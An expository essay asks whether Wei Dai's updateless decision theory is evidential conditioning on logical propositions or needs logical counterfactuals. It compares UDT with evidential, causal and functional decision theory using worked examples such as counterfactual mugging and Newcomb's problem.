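# Is updateless decision theory evidential conditioning on logical facts?

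## The original theory and the question about it

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Under most decision theories, an agent should compare its options by expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the agent's taking the option. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the option would cause and holds everything else fixed.

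In Dai's theory, the agent is a computer program, and it chooses the output of the mathematical function that the program computes. A component that Dai named the "mathematical intuition" supplies the probabilities, but he barely specified how it works. Readers have since disagreed about whether those probabilities are ordinary conditional probabilities, with "this program returns this output" as the condition. If they are, UDT is a form of evidential decision theory that conditions on logical facts; otherwise, the mathematical intuition needs some other kind of reasoning.

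### The 2009 design

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code, S. A bit string X holds all the AI's memories and sensory data, and the AI must choose an output string Y. "Run S" doesn't answer the question of what to output, because the question is what S should be. Dai therefore compares outputs by what follows if S, on input X, returns Y instead of some other string Z.

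He begins with consequences inside computations. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y instead of Z, and anyone who knows the program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. A second program may contain, instead of S, a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S for the same input, so its run also depends on the choice. S′ might also be less closely related to S, returning only the first bit of S's output or matching S on only some inputs. Dai calls these wider effects "logical consequences".

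The physical universe comes in as one more program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, so it carries a list of world programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Its utility function U attaches to vectors E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is the full execution history of P1, E2 that of P2, and so on down the list. When S receives an input X, it goes through these steps:

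1. For each possible output Y, the mathematical intuition module examines the world programs and produces a probability distribution P_Y over the vectors E.
2. For each Y, S computes the expected utility EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) · U(E), summing over all the vectors.
3. S returns the output Y* with the highest sum.

One reader commenting on the post asked how the choice could affect the sum when neither P_Y nor U takes Y* as an argument. The choice affects the sum through the subscript in P_Y, since each candidate output has its own distribution, while the utility function is the same for all of them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a short formal restatement, makes this explicit by writing the module as a function M(X, Y, E) of the input, the output and the histories. For each pair of X and Y, the function's values must be nonnegative and add up to 1.

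P_Y has to cover only uncertainty about mathematics. Where the agent's concern for one world program is independent of its concern for the others, Dai splits its preferences into a weight for each program and a utility for each history. The weights are part of U, and they play the role that probabilities of possible worlds play in other theories. The remaining uncertainty is mathematical because each program's code determines how it runs, and the agent knows the code but cannot tell exactly what it will do.

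### Counterfactual mugging

Dai tried the design on a puzzle from the same forum. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest being named Omega, which can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has come up tails. Paying at that point gains the agent nothing, although agents disposed to pay do better on average over many tosses.

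Dai's version is a short Python program with the faces reversed, so Omega asks for money on heads. The program takes the face of the coin as its argument and starts the agent's balance at $100. On heads, it runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, instead of running S, it calls a function named Omega_Predict, which takes S and the input "heads" and returns a prediction of what S would do. It adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent maximises half the utility of its final balance on heads plus half the utility of its final balance on tails, and Dai lets utility equal dollars.

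Suppose that S has just received "heads". The heads run is easy: the balance ends at 0 if S gives and at 100 if it refuses. The tails run depends on Omega_Predict, and here the module enters. Let q be the probability it assigns to the prediction "give $100" when the output under evaluation is to give, and r the probability it assigns to the same prediction when the output under evaluation is to refuse. Then:

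- EU(give) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q
- EU(refuse) = ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000r) = 100 + 5,000r

With a perfect predictor, q is 1 and r is 0, so giving is worth $5,050 and refusing $100. Dai says only that giving must make the prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". With his payoffs, giving is better whenever q exceeds r by more than 0.01. If the module sets q equal to r, refusing is better by $50. The decision therefore depends on q and r, and the only procedure Dai offers for setting them is to look inside the predictor's code and try to judge how accurate it is.

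After seeing heads, an agent that updated on its input would set the probability of the tails run to zero, compare a balance of 0 with a balance of 100, and refuse. S instead keeps the weight of both runs at one half and uses the input only to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing. Dai stressed in the discussion under his post that the AI keeps using its original probabilities whatever input it sees, and he credited the idea to Nesov. The word "updateless" in the theory's later name refers to this feature.

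Dai still lets S ignore any program that never calls S with X and is logically independent of S's output on X, because such a program contributes the same amount to the sum for every Y and cannot change the ranking. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) says that universes containing copies of the agent in other states of knowledge likewise add a constant term. In the mugging, the tails run never calls S with "heads", but S cannot ignore it because Omega_Predict logically depends on S's answer on "heads".

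Ignoring the irrelevant programs can have the same effect as ordinary Bayesian learning. Dai's other example is an urn with five red and five white balls. S sees the draws so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and it wants the best average score over every possible order of drawing. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" matters only in the orders that begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The best answer p therefore maximises (4/9) log p + (5/9) log(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first draw would give the same probability, but S reaches it without changing the weight of any order.

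### Evidential decision theory and Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the evidential rule in a form that makes comparison with Dai's sum easy. For an observation x, the agent takes the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | x, a) · U(o), summing over the possible outcomes o.

The bar in P(o | a) denotes ordinary conditioning, so P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a). This is defined only when P(a) is above zero, and actions with probability zero are not considered.

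Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual illustration. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes, putting the million in the opaque one if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

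Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely to do either. It then gives probability 0.495 to "I take one box and it is full", and dividing by the 0.5 for "I take one box" yields 0.99. Any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1 would yield 0.99 again. The two expected utilities are:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

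EDT recommends one box. CDT recommends both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Dai's rule and the evidential rule both sum probability times utility, but the evidential rule conditions on both the observation x and the action a. Conditioning on x makes a standard EDT agent refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, because given heads, paying leaves it with nothing and refusing leaves it with $100. Dai's rule does not condition on the input, so UDT is not textbook EDT. That difference concerns only x, which leaves open whether removing x from the evidential formula and keeping a would give UDT.

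*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes evidential reasoning as taking expected utility conditional on a sentence stating that the agent takes action a. In most discussions the sentence describes a physical event, such as a hand reaching for one box. For Dai's agent the natural sentence is "S returns Y on input X". This is a mathematical statement, like one about the sum of two numbers, and its truth does not depend on an event in any particular place. Conditioning on it requires probabilities for mathematical statements.

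### Probabilities for mathematical statements

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that logic alone decides. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The definition of π determines whether the claim is true, so a reasoner whose beliefs respect basic logical constraints must give it probability 1 or 0. Most people have no idea which is right, and a sensible credence for them would be near one in ten. Logical uncertainty means giving such statements probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

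A smaller case shows how conditioning could work here. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sum 6288 + 1048, which is 7336. Suppose someone adds it in a hurry and thinks the answer is 90% likely to be 7336 and 10% likely to be 7326, because she may have added a carry that was not there. She also has a calculator that she trusts to be right 99 times in 100. Her probability that it shows 7326, given that the sum is 7326, is 0.099 / 0.1, or 0.99. It is necessarily false that the sum is 7326, but she can still condition on it because she has not yet ruled it out. Once she redoes the sum carefully and rules out 7326, the denominator becomes zero and the conditional probability is undefined.

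Dai's agent is in the same position with its own program. Until it finishes deliberating, it does not know what S returns on X, and the world programs contain things, such as Omega_Predict, that behave like the calculator next door. In 2009 Dai had no theory of the probabilities of logical facts. His post lists the treatment of logical uncertainty as an open problem and calls maximising expected utility under it a temporary placeholder. In the discussion he wrote that the proposal had "huge gaps that need to be filled". *Logical Induction* (2016) gave a partial answer, a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement of a formal language and refines them over time. If late digits of π are hard to predict, for instance, it learns to give about 10% probability to the claim that a given one is a 7. It also assigns probabilities to statements about the outputs of long computations,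 such as "S returns Y on X".

### The question

The question now has an exact form. For an agent with program S and input X, does the following hold for every output Y and every vector of histories E?

P_Y(E) = P(E | "S returns Y on X")

The right-hand side requires a single probability function P that covers both the histories and the propositions about S's output, while the left-hand side requires only a separate distribution for each Y.

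Taken as bare algebra, the equation is very easy to satisfy. Start from any family of distributions P_Y whatever. Attach a positive weight to each output so that the weights add up to 1, and multiply each P_Y by its weight. The products form a joint distribution over outputs and histories, and conditioning that distribution on an output returns the original P_Y. Some function P will therefore always do. The claim gets its content from a further demand, that P be the agent's actual state of logical uncertainty before it chooses, including its uncertainty about what it will itself return. Under that demand the distributions must average out to what the agent already expects:

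P(E) = Σ P("S returns Y on X") · P_Y(E), summing over the outputs Y.

Suppose an agent in the mugging thinks it is 60% likely to give, with q at 0.99 and r at 0.01. If q and r are conditional probabilities, the agent's overall probability that Omega_Predict returns "give $100" must be 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598. A logical counterfactual is a supposition about what would hold if a mathematical function returned something it may not in fact return, and it need not obey this equation. It describes how the predictor's answer would vary with S's, which does not depend on the agent's forecast of its own behaviour.

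Dai's mugging example does not distinguish the two readings. Omega_Predict matches S because it examines S, so learning that S gives and supposing that S gave lead to the same view of the prediction. The wording of the post does not help much either. Dai writes of "logical consequences" and of a choice that must "affect" the run of another program, which suggests dependence. He also writes that choosing an output "makes it more likely" that the predictor will return a certain answer, which fits either reading. In the formula he puts a subscript where an evidential theorist would put a bar, and he never says how P_Y relates to any prior probability over S's outputs. McAllister's restatement uses the subjunctive, as the probability of the histories "if the UDT1 algorithm were to return output Y", but he was trying to tidy the notation, and a single verb form is weak evidence of what Dai meant.

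Eliezer Yudkowsky, then working on an unpublished rival called timeless decision theory, congratulated Dai in a comment on the post. He wrote that treating a decision's consequences as those of "that logical program outputting a particular decision" was also the key insight behind his own theory. The two agreed on what the agent is choosing, but their theories differed on whether to condition on it.

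Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the same family of theories, separated the two matters in a forum comment in 2019. People usually sort decision theories into causal, evidential and logical, as though these were three rival answers to one question. Demski said that he thinks of two distinctions instead, one between causal and evidential and one between logical and not logical. What people mean by logical counterfactuals is then more or less the option that is both causal and logical, with an intuition of "logical causality" behind it. Set out as a grid, his distinctions leave room for a fourth theory:

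| | The supposition is about a physical act | The supposition is about the output of a decision function |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidential: condition on it** | EDT | conditioning on "S returns Y on X" |
| **Causal: intervene on it** | CDT | functional decision theory |

In functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a 2017 paper, the agent intervenes on a variable that stands for the output of its decision function, much as a causal theorist intervenes on a variable for the act. They mention in a footnote that some of their colleagues hope to see "an evidential version of FDT", which would condition on the output instead. They did not adopt this version because the agent has to consider outputs that its program does not return, and they had no formal definition of conditional probability that would work with false logical sentences. Dai later made clear that he had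 the evidential version in mind for UDT from the start.

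## The case that the theory conditions on a logical proposition

In a 2019 LessWrong discussion of why Yudkowsky and Soares gave functional decision theory (FDT) a new name when it has so much in common with UDT, part of the answer came from an email by Nate Soares that his colleague Rob Bensinger had posted on the site. Soares wrote that one reason was that Dai did not endorse FDT's "causal-graph-style counterpossible reasoning". A counterpossible is a supposition that cannot be true, which FDT handles by intervening on a diagram of what depends on what. As Soares remembered it, Dai wanted the same reasoning to come from "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution", and this was a reason he declined to be a co-author. Soares had tried to make the paper's formal part general enough to allow for Dai's version, although the paper's emphasis was elsewhere.

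Another member then asked Dai why he held this position. Dai answered that conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant, and that he knew of no compelling argument for the causal-graph approach. He granted that evidential UDT had unresolved problems and was happy for people to look into the causal alternative, but he was not convinced that it would solve them. He added that he had originally specified UDT as conditioning, so if he put his name to a paper about a causal-style theory, people would wonder what had changed his mind.

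The claim that conditioning is simpler has some support. An agent that is unsure about mathematics needs a probability function anyway, and conditioning requires nothing else. An intervention also requires a diagram showing which mathematical facts depend on which, and in an earlier exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky had called the step that produces the diagram "still magic". But a simple rule can give wrong answers, so Dai's first two reasons support conditioning only if it handles the decision problems well.

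### Why the condition mentions source code

One participant in the 2019 discussion could not see why UDT needs logical uncertainty, since Newcomb's problem and most of the other standard cases seem to work without it. Dai replied that UDT needs it just to define conditioning on an action. If an agent computes its expected utility given "I make this decision", its designer has to specify what "I" refers to. The designer could make "I" a primitive element of the agent's picture of the world, but Dai thought that this "runs into all kinds of problems". He replaced "I make this decision" with the logical proposition that a certain source code outputs a certain action or policy.

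The participant asked for a simple problem where this matters, and the reply pointed to the counterfactual mugging in the 2009 post. There, Omega asks for money only in the heads run. No event the agent could describe as "I hand over $100" happens in the tails run, so conditioning on that event would make heads certain and leave the $10,000 out of the calculation. The proposition "S returns 'give $100' on the input 'heads'" has the same truth value whichever way the coin falls, so the agent can consider what it implies about Omega_Predict in the tails run. If two computers run S on the same input, the proposition covers both, and the agent need not work out which computer it is.

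Another participant in the same discussion described a drawback of this solution. The agent's code has only one possible output, so a close enough examination would show that any other output is logically inconsistent. To judge how good the other outputs would be, the agent needs a probability distribution that does not yet rule them out, like that of the hurried adder who has not checked her sum.

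One contributor noted that a standard game-theoretic model can express a form of UDT that is enough for problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. The modeller then has to specify which choices belong to the agent and what depends on them, whereas in Dai's version the agent is supposed to work that out from the source code.

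### Newcomb's problem in one table

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is itself a program, Q, which analyses S and returns a guess about it. The agent has the code of both programs but has not yet traced either of them to the end. Suppose its probabilities for what they return are as follows (the numbers are only for illustration):

| | Q returns "one box" | Q returns "both boxes" | Total |
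|---|---|---|---|
| **S returns "one box"** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **S returns "both boxes"** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every cell is a probability for a statement of mathematics. The 0.05 in the upper row is the agent's probability that S returns "one box" while Q, having analysed S, gets it wrong. To condition on an output, the agent takes the row for that output and divides by the row's total:

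- P(Q returns "one box" | S returns "one box") = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9
- P(Q returns "one box" | S returns "both boxes") = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1

With the usual contents of the boxes, and utility equal to dollars, the agent gets:

- EU("one box") = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- EU("both boxes") = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

S returns "one box". With other numbers, taking one box is better whenever the first conditional probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. If every cell were 0.25, the agent would regard Q's guess as unrelated to S's output, both conditional probabilities would be 0.5, and taking both boxes would be better by $1,000.

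For any set of world programs, the rule is the same:

EU(Y) = Σ P(E | "S returns Y on X") · U(E), summing over the vectors of histories E.

The calculation uses no causal graph. The table does not show whether Q's output depends on S's, S's depends on Q's, or both depend on a third fact, and the rule does not require that information. Supporters of this reading consider this an advantage, since nobody has to decide how one mathematical fact could cause another. Critics object that in some problems the missing information should change the choice.

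### Conditioning on the act and conditioning on the input

An obvious objection to calling UDT evidential is that, unlike textbook EDT, it does not condition on the observation. One commenter on *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory*, a 2012 LessWrong post, had given up EDT because of a case where this matters, a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Omega puts $1 million in box A if it expects that the agent would take only box A on seeing the million there, and otherwise leaves box A empty. Box B always holds $1,000. An EDT agent that sees the million conditions on its being there, so it compares $1,000,000 for taking only box A with $1,001,000 for taking both, and takes both. Since Omega can foresee this, an EDT agent never finds the million.

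The table above can serve again if its statements are now about what S returns on the input "full". Suppose also that S takes both boxes when it sees an empty box A, where it has nothing to lose. A mistaken guess by Q then changes which box S sees:

- EU("one box" on "full") = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100
- EU("both boxes" on "full") = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

This agent takes one box even when it sees that box A is full. Both agents use conditional probabilities, but they condition on different things. The EDT agent's condition includes "box A is full", which rules out every possibility in which the box is empty. The other agent's condition mentions "full" only in the statement "S returns 'one box' on the input 'full'". That statement can be true when box A is empty, because it is about what S would do given that input, not whether S receives it.

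People in these discussions often failed to distinguish conditioning on data from conditioning on the agent's own output. In one exchange, a participant arguing from the statistics of causal inference complained that UDT "tries to extend EDT" and therefore must fail whenever a hidden common cause produces a correlation. An opponent doubted this because UDT "never even conditions on data". The opponent was right about that, but an agent that doesn't condition on its data can still condition on its own output, and correlations with that output could mislead it.

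In what Demski calls "updateless EDT", an EDT agent chooses a policy as soon as it comes into existence, before it has observed anything. An EDT agent that could rewrite itself would have some reason to adopt such a policy. In the 2012 discussion, one participant expected it to make "a blanket precommitment" for all problems of this kind, and another replied that it would do so only for problems that had not yet started. For example, in Parfit's hitchhiker, an EDT traveller still in the desert would bind himself to pay if he could, but once he is safely in town he has no evidential reason to pay.

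For UDT, then, "evidential" can describe only how the agent compares its outputs. It judges, from its original state of uncertainty, how good the news would be that S returns Y on X.

Deleting the observation from the evidential formula takes some care. *The Happy Dance Problem* recounts that participants in a research retreat realised updateless decision theory was hard to define even with ordinary Bayesian probabilities and no uncertainty about mathematics. They wrote up a possible solution, but it was not very satisfying. The mugging shows part of the difficulty. An agent who is not thinking about source code might try to evaluate refusal by conditioning on "if the coin lands heads, I refuse", read as "either it does not land heads, or I refuse". Suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that it would give. The sentence then has probability 0.55, which is 0.5 for tails plus 0.05 for heads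 and refusal. Conditioning on it raises the probability of tails to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. Conditioning on "if the coin lands heads, I give" raises it only to 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, so the agent's choice of policy would seem to affect a fair coin.

Dai's proposition avoids this. A tails result does not make "S returns 'refuse' on 'heads'" true, so an agent that regards the coin as independent of its own code keeps the probability of tails at one half whichever output it considers. This works because the condition is stated in terms of S, and only an agent that knows its own source code can use it.

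### Dai's comments from 2009 to 2013

Dai's claim that he originally specified UDT as conditioning goes beyond the 2009 post, which doesn't specify how the module works. One passage suggests a different procedure. In the urn example, Dai says that S could approximate the best predictions by brute force, generating random functions from draws to predictions and computing what the average score would be if S were to implement each one. This amounts to replacing S with a function and running the program. Conditioning and replacement agree in the urn problem because the program calls S directly and contains nothing else that resembles S.

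At the time, a writer could use the phrase "conditional probability" without taking the evidential side. In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky explained what his timeless decision theory would do in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He said that the theory was for finding "the conditional probability of the other agent cooperating" given that an agent in one's own position cooperates, yet timeless decision theory relies on causal graphs.

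A later exchange between the two men is more informative. They discussed a puzzle from Gary Drescher in which an agent can choose among actions A1, A2, A3 and so on, and the value of each action is its number. While considering A6, the agent might reason, "I maximise utility, and I know that A7 is worth 7, so if I choose A6, it must be worth at least 7." An agent that trusted this argument would have no reason to prefer A7.

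Dai first answered that S "is simply not programmed to think that". To evaluate A6, S would simulate the world program with "return A6" in its place and find a value of 6. He added that this assumed the mathematical intuition module works by simulation. Yudkowsky replied that the agent needed a causal graph with something like surgery on it, so that supposing an action would not lead to conclusions about why the agent had chosen it. He allowed that Dai might find a similar method for logical uncertainty without causation, and said that would be very interesting.

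Dai returned to the point after reading a paper by Judea Pearl, whose work on causal graphs Yudkowsky was drawing on. He wrote that when he predicts the consequences of choosing A6, he does want to assume that A6 has higher expected utility than A7. Another agent very similar to him might be about to make the same decision, and he should predict that it will choose A6 too. He saw no danger in the assumption, because it disappears once the prediction is finished. The agent then applies its utility function to the predicted histories without using the assumption.

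This is the strongest early evidence for Dai's account of what he meant. Conditioning on "S returns A6" lets us draw conclusions about S's reasons, and through them about other agents with similar reasons. The kind of intervention Yudkowsky wanted is meant to block the inference to S's reasons. Dai was defending that inference and did not yet see a need for the graph.

A 2013 comment by Dai is less clear. Yudkowsky had suggested that UDT draws a sharp line between the agent and its environment, leaving no room for parts of the world that merely correlate with the agent. Dai answered that he had meant the theory to handle such correlations "naturally", although the 2009 post is mostly about exact logical relationships. This fits an evidential reading well, but in the same comment he guessed that his module was the same as the "general-logical-consequence algorithm" that Yudkowsky's theory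 uses, which was supposed to supply counterfactuals. Demski, who is sympathetic to updateless EDT, describes the module in the original theory as taking "some sort of logical counterfactual". Dai's comments show that he treated an output as evidence some years before 2019, but he had not yet written conditioning into the theory.

### Formal versions

Vanessa Kosoy, posting as Squark, wrote down such a rule in early 2014 in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. She credited its treatment of logical uncertainty to Benja Fallenstein. That treatment starts with a formal system F and tosses a fair coin for every statement in its language, so each has probability one half of being true. It then discards every assignment of truth values that leads to a contradiction within a proof of length D, where D is the amount of reasoning the agent can do. P_D(s) is the probability of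 statement s among the remaining assignments. A statement with a short proof has probability 1, and a statement longer than D stays at one half.

For an algorithm A with a possible output c, Kosoy defines the value of c as

V_D(c) = E_D(U | "A produces c" is true),

where E_D is the expected value of the utility U under these probabilities. This is Dai's 2019 description as an explicit formula.

A case with two statements, "S returns 'one box'" and "Q returns 'one box'", shows where the correlation comes from. The coins make the four combinations of truth values equally likely, so initially the first statement carries no information about the second. Now suppose that a short proof from the code of the two programs shows that they return the same thing. The two combinations in which S and Q differ are then contradictory and drop out, so the probability that Q returns "one box", given that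 S does, rises from one half to 1. The agent did not need to know which output S would return.

The method depends on a difference in proof length. In a comment, Kosoy considers an agent whose utility is u0 if it outputs 0 and u1 if it outputs 1. The proof that an output leads to its utility is short, while a proof of what the agent outputs is long. For a range of values of D, the agent has the short proof but not the long one, and the rule correctly assigns u0 to output 0 and u1 to output 1. When D is large enough to refute "A produces c", the formula no longer gives a value, so Kosoy uses the largest D at which it still does. One commenter doubted that the probabilities of undecidable statements converge as D increases. Kosoy answered that this does not matter as long as the utility function is computable.

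Kosoy's post also departs from ordinary EDT. To measure how good it would be for a robot to run a program Q0, given weighted hypotheses about the universe, she takes each hypothesis separately, conditions on the logical statement that the robot in that universe runs Q0, and then averages the results with the original weights. She rejects the more obvious definition, the average utility over all the hypotheses conditional on the robot's program being Q0, as wrong "for roughly the same reasons EDT is wrong".

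Suppose there are two equally weighted hypotheses. In the first, the universe is rich and its engineers install program A. In the second, it is poor and they install program B. The program does not affect the wealth of either universe. Conditioning across the hypotheses makes A look better than B, because "the program is A" implies that the universe is rich. Kosoy's definition gives A and B the same value as long as the agent's limited reasoning treats the program and the wealth as unrelated within each universe. Dai's design has a similar safeguard, because conditioning on S's output cannot change the weights of the world programs. The agent's choice therefore cannot be misleading evidence about a physical fact that differs between world programs, although it might still be misleading evidence about a mathematical fact.

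Kosoy noted that, unlike in the usual form of UDT, the decision-maker in her setting does not know its own algorithm with certainty. She thought this uncertainty was real and that decision theory had to account for it. For a human, it is hard to see what the S in "S returns Y on X" would be.

Versions of UDT that use proofs in place of probabilities are also close to conditioning. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if the agent returns this value, the universe returns that value". One participant in a forum exchange asked whether this was just an elaborate way of assigning conditional probabilities. If "when a holds, o holds" is true, he suggested, then P(o | a) should be 1. That is correct for any probability function that assigns probability 1 to the statement and a positive probability to a. Such a proof can therefore stand in for conditioning in the extreme case where the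 consequence is certain given the action.

Support for the evidential reading has continued in forum comments, usually with reservations. One commenter on a formalisation of UDT with probabilistic oracles called conditioning on logical facts "still my leading contender", though he thought most people were not very optimistic about it. He also thought the question was hard to settle, because the answer seems to depend on which method of logical uncertainty the agent uses. A commenter on *Understanding Updatelessness in the Context of EDT and CDT* thought the kind of supposition UDT uses was much closer to updateless EDT than to updateless CDT. Demski found it plausible that every example he had seen in favour of causal reasoning had a better solution, in which the agent takes the right updateless perspective and then chooses whatever has the highest conditional expected utility. He went on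 to construct a case against that view, but he did not think anyone had adequately shown that updateless CDT is superior.

One attraction of this view is that the tools for conditioning already exist. In comments on a draft critique of FDT, Demski counted logical induction as significant progress, but said researchers had so far been able to use it only for a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". He wrote that an agent that reasons this way behaves like an FDT agent in some problems but not in general.

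## The case that the theory needs logical counterfactuals

On the rival reading, an agent that asks "what if S returned Y?" supposes that a mathematical function has the value Y, works out what would change as a result, and holds everything else fixed. An agent that conditions asks what it would believe if it learned that S returns Y. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, illustrates the difference with the shooting of John F. Kennedy. If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, since we know that Kennedy was shot. It doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. To judge that claim, we have to imagine Oswald not shooting and work out what would have happened next. FDT applies this second kind of supposition to the output of the agent's decision function.

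### What depends on a function

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation the agent has to follow "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will agree about 6288 + 1048 even if humans built one and aliens built the other. Ordinary causation is a special case, as when a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. When an FDT agent evaluates an output, it imagines changes in everything that depends on its decision function's output and in nothing else.

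Ideally the theory would have an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities on the supposition that the sentence is true. It could then say, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define such an operator, so they give the agent a graph, G, along with its probabilities, P. The graph is like the ones Judea Pearl uses for causation, with arrows from each variable to those it affects, but some of its nodes stand for the outputs of mathematical functions. If x is what the agent has observed and V is its utility, FDT chooses the action a that maximises

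E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here "do" is Pearl's symbol for an intervention, and FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a variable in the agent's own model. The variable stands for the output that the agent is now trying to settle, and the agent can have a name for that output without knowing its value. The formula amounts to this procedure:

1. Find the node for the output of the decision function on the input received.
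2. Cut any arrows that point to this node, and set it to a candidate action.
3. Follow the arrows that leave it, and recalculate every variable they reach. Leave the other variables as they were.
4. Work out the expected utility, repeat for the other actions, and choose the best.

Causal decision theory follows the same steps but starts from a node for the physical act. It also conditions on the observation x, whereas FDT uses x only to find the right node. In this respect FDT treats its input the way Dai's S does.

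In Newcomb's problem, the node for the decision function has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction. A separate variable for the predictor's accuracy also has an arrow to the prediction, and it takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box and the act together determine the payoff. The box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent sets the function to "one box", and with probability 0.01 if the agent sets it to "both boxes". The expected utilities are therefore $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same figures that conditioning gave.

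No arrow points to the decision function in this graph, so step 2 cuts nothing. Intervening on a node with no incoming arrows gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. An agent reasoning from its original state of uncertainty will get different answers from the two methods only if something lies upstream of its output.

Conditioning and intervention also differ when the agent's probability for an output is zero, because conditioning divides by that probability and intervention doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares use this difference to answer the common objection that an FDT agent should take both boxes once it foresees taking one, since it is then nearly sure that the million is there. To evaluate taking both, the agent supposes that its function returns "both boxes", which also changes the prediction. Its confidence about its actual choice doesn't affect this calculation.

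### Why Yudkowsky and Soares reject conditioning

One of their examples is a philosophical puzzle called the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that the probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes and death in place of an empty box. An EDT agent that works from the probabilities alone must treat the two problems alike, so it takes one box and refuses to smoke. An FDT agent has different graphs for them, because the prediction depends on its decision function and the cancer does not, so it takes one box and smokes.

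Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion puzzle "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters the EDT agent from smoking would not exist. They prefer an example in which an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check.

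Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million, and that the agent thinks the chance that her decision procedure will tell her to take the $100 is only one in a billion. Conditional on her taking the $100, the probability that a ray caused it is about 0.999. She therefore expects to lose about $899 conditional on taking the $100, and to gain about $1 conditional on taking the $1. An EDT agent takes the $1, and her beliefs turn out to be accurate. An FDT agent ignores the correlation between the ray and taking the $100, and takes the $100.

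This is a good objection to conditioning on the physical act, but a much weaker one to the evidential reading of UDT. A cosmic ray can change what the agent's hand does, but not what S returns as a mathematical function. Given "S returns 'take $100'", the probability of a ray is still one in a million and the expected gain is almost exactly $100, so an agent that conditions on this proposition takes the $100, as the FDT agent does.

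The smoking lesion is similarly weak as an objection if the agent knows its own code. Arbital discusses a parallel case in which a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an agent wonders whether petting one is evidence that it is infected. An agent that knows its own algorithm has already learned whatever the algorithm reveals about infection, so petting the cat tells it nothing more. A critic of the evidential reading of UDT needs a case where S's output is correlated with a mathematical fact that S does not control, as in a logical version of a blackmail puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares also use.

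The formal part of their paper is more open to conditioning than these arguments suggest. It starts from a general formula for expected utility that leaves the connective between an act and its outcomes unspecified, and it treats EDT, CDT and FDT as three interpretations of that connective. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they use graphs for simplicity, that their results need only the independence relations the graphs encode, and that some causal and functional decision theorists do not fully endorse the equations. Other footnotes add that they would prefer the agent to choose policies. Arbital's formula for FDT has an operator that the primer describes as "logical-conditioning or logical counterfactual", with no general algorithm for computing it. The primer treats timeless decision theory and proof-based theories as special ways of computing this operator. Someone who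 favours conditioning could accept this general scheme and reject only the graph.

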